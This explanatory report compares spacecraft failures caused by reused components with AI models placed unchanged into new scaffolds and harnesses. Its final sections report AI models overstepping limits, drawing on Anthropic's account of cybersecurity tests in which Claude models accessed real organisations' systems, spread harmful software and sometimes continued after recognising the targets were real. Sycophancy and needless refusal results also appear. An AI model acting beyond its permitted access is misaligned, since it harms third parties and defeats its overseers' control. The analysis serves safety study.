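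A manual for the legs and their sensors could also have warned that a sensor may switch on for up to about 33 milliseconds as its leg unfolds. Leveson notes that JPL's board similarly recommended that future projects identify every hardware input to the software and document its character in the system requirements. The manual would have needed updating during the project, because the engineers measured the signal in June 1997, nine months after they wrote the requirements.

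## Similar losses since 2016

By 2016 the reports on Ariane 5 and Mars Polar Lander were at least 16 years old, and the main reuse rules were in force. Over the next seven years, a European Mars lander, a Russian rocket stage and a Japanese Moon lander still failed in a similar way. The official accounts attribute all three losses to software, models or specifications rather than broken hardware.

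### Schiaparelli, October 2016

ESA built Schiaparelli to test a Mars landing before a larger mission planned for 2020. It crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. In *EXOMARS 2016*, Tolker-Nielsen (2017) reported the findings of the independent inquiry he chaired as ESA's inspector general.

The lander's radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's own axis. To convert this distance into a height, the guidance program needed the lander's tilt angle. It calculated the angle by adding up the rotation that another sensor, the inertial measurement unit (IMU), had measured since before the lander entered the atmosphere.

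| Seconds after the parachute command | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1 | The parachute inflates and the IMU saturates |
| 40 | The front heat shield drops away |
| 56 | The radar switches on |
| 83 | The program starts to use the radar's readings, although they contradict its own estimate |
| 86 | The lander releases its parachute |
| 88 | The thrusters start |
| 91 | The thrusters stop, 3.7 kilometres above the ground |
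| 125 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 metres per second |
| 162 | Planned time of landing |

The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander began to swing about 2.5 times a second. It swung faster than the IMU could measure, so the IMU flagged its reading as saturated. While the flag was up, the guidance program calculated the lander's attitude as if it were turning steadily at the IMU's maximum rate, when it was swinging back and forth. The calculated attitude ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, showing the lander as almost upside down.

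The engineers expected the flag to stay up for 15 milliseconds. It stayed up for about a second, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress*. The error grows roughly in proportion to that time, so a 15-millisecond flag would have caused an error of about 2.5 degrees (165 × 0.015). Tolker-Nielsen thought the landing would probably have succeeded in that case.

The false attitude did no harm until the radar came on. In simplified form, the program then calculated

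height = distance to the ground × cos(tilt)

For a lander hanging straight down, the cosine of the tilt is 1. At a tilt of 165 degrees it is −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 kilometres becomes a height of −3.6 kilometres. The program did not check that the height was above zero. It did compare the radar with the IMU, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that any such conflict would come from a faulty radar. Because the lander could not land without a radar, they had designed the program to use its readings anyway, and it combined them with the wrong attitude.

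A negative estimated height met the condition for releasing the parachute and also the condition for stopping the thrusters, which depended on the lander's energy, a combination of height and speed. If the program combined the two in the usual way, a height of −3.6 kilometres contributed about −13,000 joules per kilogram on Mars, and only a speed above 160 metres per second could have outweighed that. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports that the thrusters stopped as soon as the program allowed, after 3 seconds instead of 30.

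### What nobody had measured

The inquiry found no sign of a fault in the IMU, which also worked normally in tests under similar loads. Tolker-Nielsen blamed a lack of specification by the prime contractor, which had not made the supplier focus on how long the flag lasted. Nobody recorded this duration when the project accepted the unit, or tested after delivery how the unit behaved at saturation. The flight software also did what its specification required, including reproducing a sign error that came from an incomplete requirement and that later tests showed to be harmless. By the inquiry's account, Schiaparelli therefore fits the definition of a component-interaction accident about as well as Ariane 5 does.

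The tests had a gap similar to the one in Ariane 5's testing. The test bench contained a real IMU, but engineers used it only to check its wiring and the direction of its signals. They left it out of the closed-loop tests because they could not feed it artificial motion. The simulations used a mathematical model of the IMU written by the prime contractor. The inquiry thought the supplier should have written the model or at least validated it.

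The project had not prepared for saturation because it did not expect the lander to swing so fast. It had simulated many descents with randomly varied conditions, and at least one produced a rate above 150 degrees per second, but nobody followed up with a study of the worst case. The parachute model also left out the rapid changes in a parachute's open area at supersonic speed, which the inquiry found could explain the swinging by themselves. When NASA's engineers ran a more detailed model after the crash, many of the simulated descents saturated the IMU. The project had cancelled a parachute drop test, but that test would have been subsonic and would not have revealed the problem.

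The project had replaced duplicated electronics with single units partway through because it was short of money, and the launch date then left little time for work on detecting and handling faults. The inquiry thought this had encouraged shortcuts.

The 2020 mission was to reuse much of the guidance design, the same type of radar and a parachute model based on the old one, but with a different IMU. The new IMU might have removed the long flag but not the other weaknesses. If the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, Schiaparelli would probably have landed, and Tolker-Nielsen believed that nobody would then have found those weaknesses. The 2020 project would have inherited the same parachute model with a successful landing as evidence in its favor.

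### Soyuz-Fregat from Vostochny, November 2017

On 28 November 2017 a Russian Soyuz-2.1b rocket took off from Vostochny, a new spaceport in the Russian Far East, carrying the weather satellite Meteor-M 2-1 and 18 smaller satellites. The Soyuz worked normally, but after separation its Fregat upper stage turned the wrong way, fired its engine in the wrong direction and fell back to Earth with all 19 satellites.

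A commission set up by Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, found an algorithm problem that had caused no trouble on any earlier flight (Glavkosmos, *ROSCOSMOS. SOYUZ-2.1b FAILURE INVESTIGATION COMMISSION OUTPUTS*, 2017). Fregat had flown 61 missions from Baikonur, Plesetsk and Kourou, but none with this combination of launch-pad position and flight directions.

The official statement gives no angles. RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz fails to deliver 19 satellites from Vostochny* does, but it relies partly on unnamed industry sources, so the following explanation is less certain than the commission's finding. A Soyuz rolls after lift-off to face its direction of flight. The rocket and Fregat have separate guidance systems, each with a gyro platform that must turn back to a zero position by the shortest route. The reference axes of the two systems differ by 10 degrees.

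| | Largest usual roll from the older spaceports | Vostochny, November 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Roll of the rocket | 140° | 174° |
| Angle of the Soyuz platform | 140° | 174° |
| Angle of the Fregat platform | 150° | 184° |
| Shortest route for the Fregat platform | Back 150° to 0° | Forward 176° to 360° |

Fregat's program treated the difference between platform angles of 0 and 360 degrees as a full turn still to make, although a platform points the same way at both angles. Seradata's *Soyuz 2-1B Fregat software design fault caused launch failure says Roscosmos* (2017), which draws on RussianSpaceWeb, adds that the thrusters began to turn the stage at 1 degree per second. A full turn would have taken six minutes, but the main engine fired after one minute.

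On these figures, the algorithm worked for any roll up to 170 degrees, and the roll for the launch from Vostochny exceeded that by 4 degrees. This would fit the commission's remark that the same rocket might have succeeded from Vostochny in summer, or with different drop zones for its spent stages, since either change could have altered the angles slightly.

The commission found no errors in the flight software, yet Roscosmos promised to correct the algorithm. These are consistent if the program carried out the algorithm correctly but the algorithm was wrong for angles above 180 degrees. No one can judge whether Fregat met its specification without the specification itself.

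Alexander Ivanov, the deputy head of Roscosmos, said that the problem could arise only on launches from Vostochny into sun-synchronous orbit, a near-polar orbit that weather satellites often use. Roscosmos therefore kept a Fregat launch from Baikonur on its schedule for 26 December, according to TASS's *Next launch from Vostochny spaceport to take place in late January 2018* (2017). It was a mistake to apply the algorithm's record to Vostochny, but using it for Baikonur was reasonable. Even after the loss, 61 missions without trouble from the algorithm suggested a failure rate below about 5 per cent on similar flights.

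Engineers tested the Vostochny trajectory on the ground, which is the obvious remedy after Ariane 5 when a part is reused on a new flight path. They followed the established procedures and found nothing wrong. The commission did not explain how the tests missed the fault. The old procedures probably left something out, since Roscosmos ordered new ones for simulating flights and a second commission was to examine decisions that had affected how complete the checks were.

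### Hakuto-R, April 2023

The Japanese company ispace tried to land its first spacecraft on the Moon on 26 April 2023. The lander began its descent from about 100 kilometres at 00:40 Japanese time and slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned. Its estimated altitude reached zero at about 1:43, when it was still about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending slowly until its fuel ran out, then fell. A fall from the full 5 kilometres in lunar gravity would have ended at about 127 metres per second (√(2 × 1.62 × 5,000)).

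ispace (2023) traced the error to a filter in the software. On its way to the landing site the lander crossed a cliff about 3 kilometres high at the rim of a crater. The ground dropped away, so the measured altitude jumped. The laser rangefinder had measured the jump correctly, as Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, reported. The filter worked roughly like this:

```
for each altitude reading:
    if |reading - estimate| > limit:    ignore the reading
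    otherwise:                          use it to correct the estimate
```

Suppose the program ignores any reading that differs from its estimate by more than 1 kilometre, and the lander is 10 kilometres above the high ground with a correct estimate. Past the cliff, the sensor reads 13 kilometres and the estimate is still 10, so the program ignores the reading. When the lander has descended 10 kilometres, the sensor reads 3 and the estimate is 0. The gap has stayed at 3 kilometres, so the program has ignored every correct reading in between, and in this simplified version the estimate cannot recover. The real lander's software also ignored the altitude sensor after it passed the cliff. The cliff accounts for only about 3 kilometres of the 5-kilometre error. ispace's statement does not explain the rest, but other errors could have built up once the program stopped using the sensor.

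The filter had the sensible purpose of keeping the lander stable if the sensor broke, but it relied on the ground along the route never changing height faster than the limit allowed. ispace had changed the landing site after the project's critical design review in February 2021. It took the change into account and ran many landing simulations, but concluded afterwards that these had not adequately included the terrain on the new route. Ariane 5's simulations had similarly lacked the one feature of the new context that mattered.

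### Protection against the wrong fault

Each of these landers had protection against a broken sensor that made matters worse when the sensor was working. Schiaparelli's designers planned for a faulty radar but not a faulty attitude estimate, while ispace's filter treated a large disagreement as a sensor fault. Ariane 5's shutdown rule and Mars Polar Lander's health check were also meant to protect against broken hardware.

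The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, are different because a sensor gave false readings in both. *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* (Prokop, 2024), a NASA study of 55 incidents, lists the cause as "Unanticipated software response to faulty sensor input". The sensor is only part of the explanation, because the aircraft's design turned a bad reading into a disaster. But an analyst could have found this danger with FMEA, which starts from a broken part, whereas FMEA would not have revealed the danger of the cliff on the Moon, where the sensor worked.

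The contrast also shows why engineers can't simply remove such filters. Without one, a program will accept readings from a broken sensor, though a filter that rejects unexpected readings can also discard correct ones. ispace needed a limit wide enough for the terrain and narrow enough to catch a fault, or a second source of information to tell the two apart. Schiaparelli had such a source, because a radar that receives echoes from the ground cannot be pointing at the sky, but its program did not use this information.

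### Unapplied rules or unlisted assumptions

Prause, Gerlich and Gerlich (2024) write in *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* that the specification is usually at fault, not the software, but they cite Leveson for this, so they do not support her view independently. Her view doesn't settle whether anyone could have foreseen the fault. Prokop marks some incidents as "unknown unknowns", including the 737 MAX but not Ariane 5, Mars Polar Lander or Hakuto-R, though she admits that the label is highly subjective. Her list omits Schiaparelli and the Fregat loss.

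Schiaparelli is the clearest case of a rule that nobody applied. How long the flag lasted was a fixed property of the unit, which the supplier could have stated and a test could have measured. After Ariane 5, ESA promised that equipment makers would report such behaviour, but the promise concerned rockets. Twenty-one years later, Tolker-Nielsen's inquiry recommended that Mars projects identify all the software embedded in their equipment. The assumption about the parachute was harder to list because the model that should have exposed it was wrong, though NASA's engineers had published relevant experience.

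On Hakuto-R, somebody must have chosen the filter's limit, and the team knew that the landing site had changed. A rule requiring the engineers to compare the old and new routes would have given them a good chance of noticing a 3-kilometre cliff, but they would still have needed to connect it with the filter.

The Fregat case is the strongest evidence that a list may not be enough. According to the commission, the project complied with the standards and obtained the required approvals. Whoever wrote the shortest-route rule had little reason to add that the roll must stay below 170 degrees, because launches from the spaceports then in use did not need a roll close to that. Engineers could still have found the limit without suspecting it, by simulating the rocket and Fregat together at every whole degree of roll. That would have taken 360 runs, and about ten would have failed, based on RussianSpaceWeb's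 figures. Nobody can simulate every possible parachute inflation or every stretch of lunar terrain, so for those a project depends on specialists to say which conditions to try.

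## AI models moved unchanged into new pipelines, 2024 to 2026

A large language model is a program that receives text and continues it. Nobody can test one as thoroughly as engineers could have simulated a rocket at every whole degree of roll, because its inputs are whatever people and other programs write. Companies still assess a model once and then build it into many products. The cases below involve unchanged models in new surroundings. Retraining or compressing a model makes a new component, which raises separate questions.

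### How a model becomes a component

On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. To make a product, a developer surrounds it with a scaffold. Suppose a travel company uses a model to answer customers, and one of them asks for a refund:

1. The scaffold puts the company's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, in front of the customer's message.
2. It adds memory, such as earlier messages, and documents such as the refund policy.
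3. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, for example to look something up in the booking system.
4. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.
5. A second model, or the same one with other instructions, may check the draft before the customer sees it.

The customer's words may be a small part of the text that reaches the model, and the scaffold determines what happens to the model's output. If the output is wrong, a customer in a chat window reads a wrong sentence, but if the scaffold passes the output to the booking system, the company may cancel somebody's flight. A developer can change how the scaffold assembles the input or uses the output without changing the model.

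### What a test of the bare model covers

Developers test models mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, notes that the vast majority of published safety benchmark results come from bare models, where the tester gives the model a question directly and scores its output. But Anthropic, and later OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have used scaffolds in tests for dangerous capabilities.

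A benchmark score measures a model's failure rate under one operational profile. A pipeline changes that profile and may also rewrite the questions, giving the model texts unlike any in the benchmark.

Judging whether a model met its specification is also harder than it was for a rocket part. A tester could check an inertial unit against a list of things it "shall" do. A benchmark score of 85 per cent measures performance but doesn't specify how the model must answer any particular question. For most models, the nearest equivalent of "the part met its specification" is "the model passed its tests".

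Models that pass safety tests separately can still be unsafe together. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that someone could achieve a harmful aim by dividing the work between two models. Neither would have done the whole job alone, because one refused harmful requests and the other was too weak. This resembles Weyuker's axiom that tests can be adequate for each of two programs but inadequate for the pair. However, the misuse requires a person who intends harm, so the result is little evidence of how often ordinary pipelines go wrong by accident.

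### Six models in four setups

Gringras measured what happens without such a person. He gave the February 2026 versions of six models the questions from four safety benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | What counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 800 | Answering correctly about people from different social groups, and choosing "unknown" if the passage does not settle the question |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | Choosing the true answer |
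| XSTest and OR-Bench | 500 | Refusing 125 harmful requests and answering 375 harmless ones |
| Sycophancy | 500 | Choosing an answer that does not simply agree with the user's opinion |

Each model answered every question in four ways:

- In direct use, it received the question and a short system prompt.
- In a ReAct scaffold, it alternated between written reasoning and three simple tools, such as a calculator.
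- In a multi-agent scaffold, the same model with different instructions criticised the answer, and the first copy could revise it once.
- In a map-reduce scaffold, the model split the task into sub-questions. Separate calls to the model, called workers, answered these, and a final call, the reducer, combined the results.

Gringras registered his hypotheses publicly before collecting the data. He tested six models in four setups on 2,617 questions, which gave 62,808 answers, and discarded 2,696 of them, leaving 60,112. Most of the discarded answers came from a service that had supplied the older Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, so even the model's identity needs checking.

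| Setup | Safe answers | Change from direct use (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 |

Gringras decided in advance to treat any difference within 2 points as equivalent. The ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds passed that test, but map-reduce failed it with a loss of 7.3 points, or one extra unsafe answer for about every 14 questions (1 ÷ 0.073).

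That average combines very different results. Map-reduce lowered the score on TruthfulQA by 19.3 points, from 83.5 to 64.2 per cent, but raised it by 8.4 points on XSTest and OR-Bench. On those two benchmarks, GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 37.1 per cent of harmless requests, down from 57.1 per cent, but Llama 4 also refused fewer of the harmful ones, 83.2 per cent, down from 94.4.

### How the answer options disappeared

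Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. Gringras recorded the inputs to 150 map-reduce runs on three of the models to see what the workers received. The answer options appeared in 75 of the original questions, but in only 8 of the 423 worker inputs. The reducer received all 75 sets of options.

This can produce a wrong answer. Suppose a benchmark question is how long a goldfish remembers things, and the options are "a few seconds" and "months". The model creates the sub-question "What do people know about goldfish memory?". A worker that receives only this sub-question may repeat the popular belief that the memory lasts a few seconds. The reducer receives both options, but it also receives the worker's confident statement in favour of the wrong one.

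The splitting step used one general instruction for all benchmarks, and nothing in the design ensured that the options reached the workers. The options were lost between stages, as the sentence about height was on Mars Polar Lander.

Gringras then repeated the experiment on 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ with five models, adding the options to every worker's prompt. The table gives the number of safe answers out of 200.

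| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Together the models lost 173 safe answers and recovered 103 of them, or about 60 per cent. The missing options seem to explain much, but not all, of the loss on these two benchmarks. Gringras is cautious about the exact share because the new prompt also told the workers to consider the options, and its results came from a separate run.

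He also cautions that the 7.3-point drop does not straightforwardly show that the models became less safe, though he thinks anyone who runs these benchmarks through this pipeline will see it. In another experiment he asked five models the same questions with and without answer options. Without options, scores rose by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy, and fell by 9.2 on a test of general knowledge. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open ones, so some of the gap may come from the scoring.

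That seems right, and it limits how far the study's results apply to real products, whose users rarely offer a list of options. A product that splits up its users' questions might lose a different detail, such as an allergy mentioned in the first sentence of a recipe request. The study doesn't measure how often that happens.

The effect also depends on how a developer builds the scaffold. In a small test of 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek V3.2, Gringras's map-reduce lowered accuracy by 28 points. A version built with LangChain, a widely used toolkit, lowered it by 4 points, and the workers in that version received the original question.

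### The same change, opposite effects

On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but the scores of individual models changed much more. The table shows how often each model resisted agreeing with the user. It leaves out Gemini because of the mix-up with the older version.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
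| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

Opus 4.6 led Llama 4 by 38 points in direct use, but a company that chose it for that lead would have had a lead of only 2.4 points in this pipeline. Opus fell from first place to third. Nobody could have predicted this from the direct scores or the average effect of the scaffold.

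Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. Each item in this benchmark describes a user, often with their politics or values. Opus carried these details into the sub-questions for half of the items. It resisted agreeing with the user 18.7 per cent of the time when it included them and 46.0 per cent of the time when it left them out. Llama 4 included them for a quarter of the items. When it left them out, it resisted 35.8 per cent of the time, more than three times its rate in direct use.

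This would explain the opposite shifts if splitting the question protects a model that drops the user's opinions and harms one that repeats them. But Gringras found the pattern after the fact and grouped the items by what the models wrote, so the details and the sycophancy could share another cause.

The multi-agent scaffold's small average effect also masked a trade-off. On BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent. On questions whose passage does not, the model correctly chose "unknown" slightly more often, rising from 96.8 to 98.6 per cent. The critic had instructions to look for bias, among other faults, which seem to have pushed the model towards "unknown" even when the passage was clear. Like the filter on ispace's Moon lander, the check rejected some correct answers along with wrong ones.

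Another experiment suggests that the wording of such a check matters more than its presence. Gringras ran 300 BBQ questions through chains of four calls and varied only how strongly the instructions warned against bias. Mild instructions changed each model's accuracy by less than 4 points. Aggressive instructions lowered accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. On TruthfulQA, aggressive warnings about misconceptions raised all six models' scores, by up to 18.7 points.

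### Half a per cent of the variance

Some of Gringras's results count against any broad claim that scaffolds make models unsafe. Two of his three scaffolds hardly changed the pooled score. None of the three significantly lowered any model's score on a control set of factual questions about AI. Asking the models to reason at length, without splitting the task, changed their scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points.

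He also calculated that the choice of scaffold explains 0.5 per cent of the variation in the answers and the choice of benchmark explains 15.1 per cent.

A rough calculation from the pooled rates shows why the scaffold accounts for such a small share of the variance. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, and 73.7 per cent are safe overall, so the variance of a single answer is 0.737 × 0.263, or about 0.194. The four setups have safe rates of 75.9, 75.1, 75.0 and 68.6 per cent, and the variance among those rates is about 0.00086. That is about 0.4 per cent of 0.194, close to the published figure.

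A scaffold that causes one extra unsafe answer in 14 can explain almost none of the variance, because most of the variation comes from some questions being harder than others. The calculation also averages over the models, so Opus's loss on sycophancy and Llama's gain largely cancel out. As expected, the benchmark matters more than the scaffold, because the four benchmarks measure different things and their scores in direct use run from 33.8 to 90.8 per cent. The 0.5 per cent is good evidence that scaffolds do not have a large, uniform effect, but weak evidence that moving a particular model into a particular pipeline is harmless.

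For pipelines that pass the whole question to the model, the earlier assessment was still mostly accurate on average, but the multi-agent scaffold lowered GPT-5.2's score on BBQ by 11.9 points.

Gringras lists several limits of the study:

- The scaffolds are simple versions without web search, document retrieval or long-term memory.
- The benchmarks measure bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and needless refusal. He did not test dangerous capabilities or deception.
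- He built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Without Opus, the map-reduce loss is 5.6 points instead of 7.3.
- An earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions, which may favour or handicap Opus.

He also found errors in his own measurements. The questions he first registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to test factual knowledge, so he kept them as the control set. An early keyword scoring method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Anyone who tests a pipeline can make such mistakes, so a changed score may reflect the test rather than the model.

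### Rankings of models and rankings of systems

Gringras's scaffolds were deliberately simple. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied the more elaborate scaffolds that researchers use for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It analysed 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks, including software repair, web navigation and customer service. The benchmarks measure capability, not safety.

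They asked how far a ranking would survive a change in conditions. Their measure of reliability is

reliability = signal / (signal + noise)

where the signal is the variance that reflects lasting differences between the things in the ranking, and the noise is variance that could change their order. A value of 1 means that the order would stay the same, and a value near 0 means that it is mostly chance.

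Reliability on nine benchmarks was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed pairs of a model and a scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models alone. The same data can therefore show quite firmly which complete system did better without showing which model is better.

The usual remedy for an uncertain result is to run more tests. Here it helps little, because more tasks do not remove the advantage a model gets from a scaffold that suits it. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

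V / (V + W/n)

where V is the variance between models, W is the variance that comes from how well particular models suit particular scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds. Suppose V and W are equal. With one scaffold, the reliability can never exceed 0.5, however many tasks the models attempt. With two scaffolds the ceiling is 0.67, and with ten it is 0.91. In the real data, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability by at most about 0.10. For the web navigation benchmark Online-Mind2Web, it would go from 0.148 to 0.153.

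Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely rankings of the same models agree between two scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The lowest figure is very uncertain (95 per cent interval 0.004 to 0.577) because most benchmarks in the data had only two or three scaffolds and many combinations were missing. The direction of the result is more convincing than the individual estimates.

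A scaffold can also change which tasks a system solves without changing its total score. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84 per cent probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. On Gringras's factual control set, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.8 points, but 30.9 per cent of the answers switched between right and wrong. Two pipelines with equal scores may therefore fail on different inputs, which matters if some failures do more harm than others.

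### One model, two harnesses

Changing the scaffold can have a large effect on a model's capability. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a model into small, unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and compares the number of actions it takes with the number people need. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds in September 2026. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a best score of 62.7 per cent with one and 99.9 per cent with the other.

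With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between steps and summarises long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for its models.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
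| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning-effort settings. When the settings match, the gap ranges from about 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI had already examined the cause with an earlier model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again at each move. OpenAI keeps the reasoning both when it trains its models and in its own products. When its engineers ran the public games with the reasoning kept and long conversations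 summarised instead of cut off, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

Keeping the reasoning and summarising long conversations are assumptions of use, in the terms used for reused components. A developer whose scaffold does neither gets much less ability from the same model. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize found an even larger difference in its own test of Astra.

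ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still about eight times Sol's score.

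Here the new harness made the model more capable, which can also be a safety problem. An assessor who tests a model in a poorly suited harness may conclude that it cannot do something dangerous, and that conclusion could turn out to be wrong once someone else uses a better harness.

### Grok on X, July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and published antisemitic posts. In its first statement, the Grok account mentioned blocking hate speech before Grok posts and updating the model (Bloomberg Government, *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts*, 2025). A few days later xAI apologised and instead attributed the posts to "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which it said was "independent of the underlying language model" (iHeart, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic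 Posts*, 2025).

xAI dated the update to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports, and said that it was active for 16 hours, so until about 3 p.m. the next day. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* describes the effect. An outdated instruction had slipped into Grok's system prompt, and it led the bot to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. xAI removed the old code, reworked the system and promised to publish the new system prompt.

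On this account, the update left the model unchanged and altered only its instructions. Tests of the model with its normal instructions would not have covered an old instruction restored by mistake. xAI's explanation of the cause doesn't show which tests the company had run on the model or the complete bot. Even a good record for the bot up to 7 July would have been for a system with different instructions.

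The prompt contained a line that xAI had not meant to include. Because a part of the pipeline was itself wrong, the incident is closer to the mistyped constant on the Titan rocket than to a component-interaction accident like Ariane 5. The leftover code does resemble Ariane 5's alignment function, which also stayed in a system that no longer needed it.

xAI's account calls for caution because it comes from the company itself, which had first pointed to the model. Even if every detail is correct, "independent" seems too strong. The instruction told the bot to match the posts around it, but the model wrote the words, and a model that declined to imitate extremist posts, whatever its prompt, would have done less damage. Researchers could measure how much the instruction and the model each contributed by giving the same prompt and posts to several models, as Gringras did with his benchmarks.

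### Evaluations that reached the internet, 2026

Anthropic was testing how well its Claude models could attack computer systems, using exercises in which a model has to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

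The prompts described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment. Neither company knew until the review. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

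The models also ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic puts around its public versions, to measure what the models themselves can do. Anthropic says that the usual safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, and that running models without them is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Containment was therefore an assumption of use that had to hold in every run. Anthropic says in hindsight that carefully checking all routes to the internet would have helped. As on Ariane 5, two organisations shared responsibility for a condition and neither verified it.

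Anthropic had relied on a mistaken belief that the environment was closed. It had not reused an earlier assessment of the models for a new product. Because the environment did not match its description, this was not an accident in which every part worked.

It is harder to decide whether the models also failed, and Anthropic changed its answer. In July it judged the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its makers intend. It pointed out that such exercises normally include realistic details, so realism alone would not show that a target was real.

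A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) kept the operational explanation but also identified two alignment problems. The models may have interpreted evidence in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

The runs support the later view. Anthropic describes how three models reacted when signs appeared that their targets were real:

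- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually identified the systems as real in its written reasoning, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that its action would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned, incorrectly, that it was still in a simulation.
- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

All three had received the same false information about internet access, so that information cannot explain the difference between them. But the exercises also differed, and Anthropic warns against treating them as a controlled comparison. It also mentions an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test. That test gave the model internet access on purpose, so a misconfigured environment can't explain the incident.

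Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but four of the six came from a single exercise, in which the fictional company shared its name with a real website. An assessor who looked only at the average across exercises would have missed this concentration, just as merging two classes of input hid the rare class in Bishop and Povyakalo's example.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that the environment is closed before every evaluation, and to write limits as instructions rather than claims about the environment. The claim "You do not have internet access" was false because of a mistake the model had no part in, and it gave the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone leaves the connection open.

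## Whether to assess the AI model or the whole system

Anthropic's tests reached real networks because of a mistake in the environment, but three models given the same false information behaved differently. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether an assessment should focus on the model or the system around it. Some follow Leveson and treat safety as a property of the whole system, while the largest developers mostly start from the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve developers' policies, begins with capability thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities would pose a severe risk.

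### The case for assessing systems

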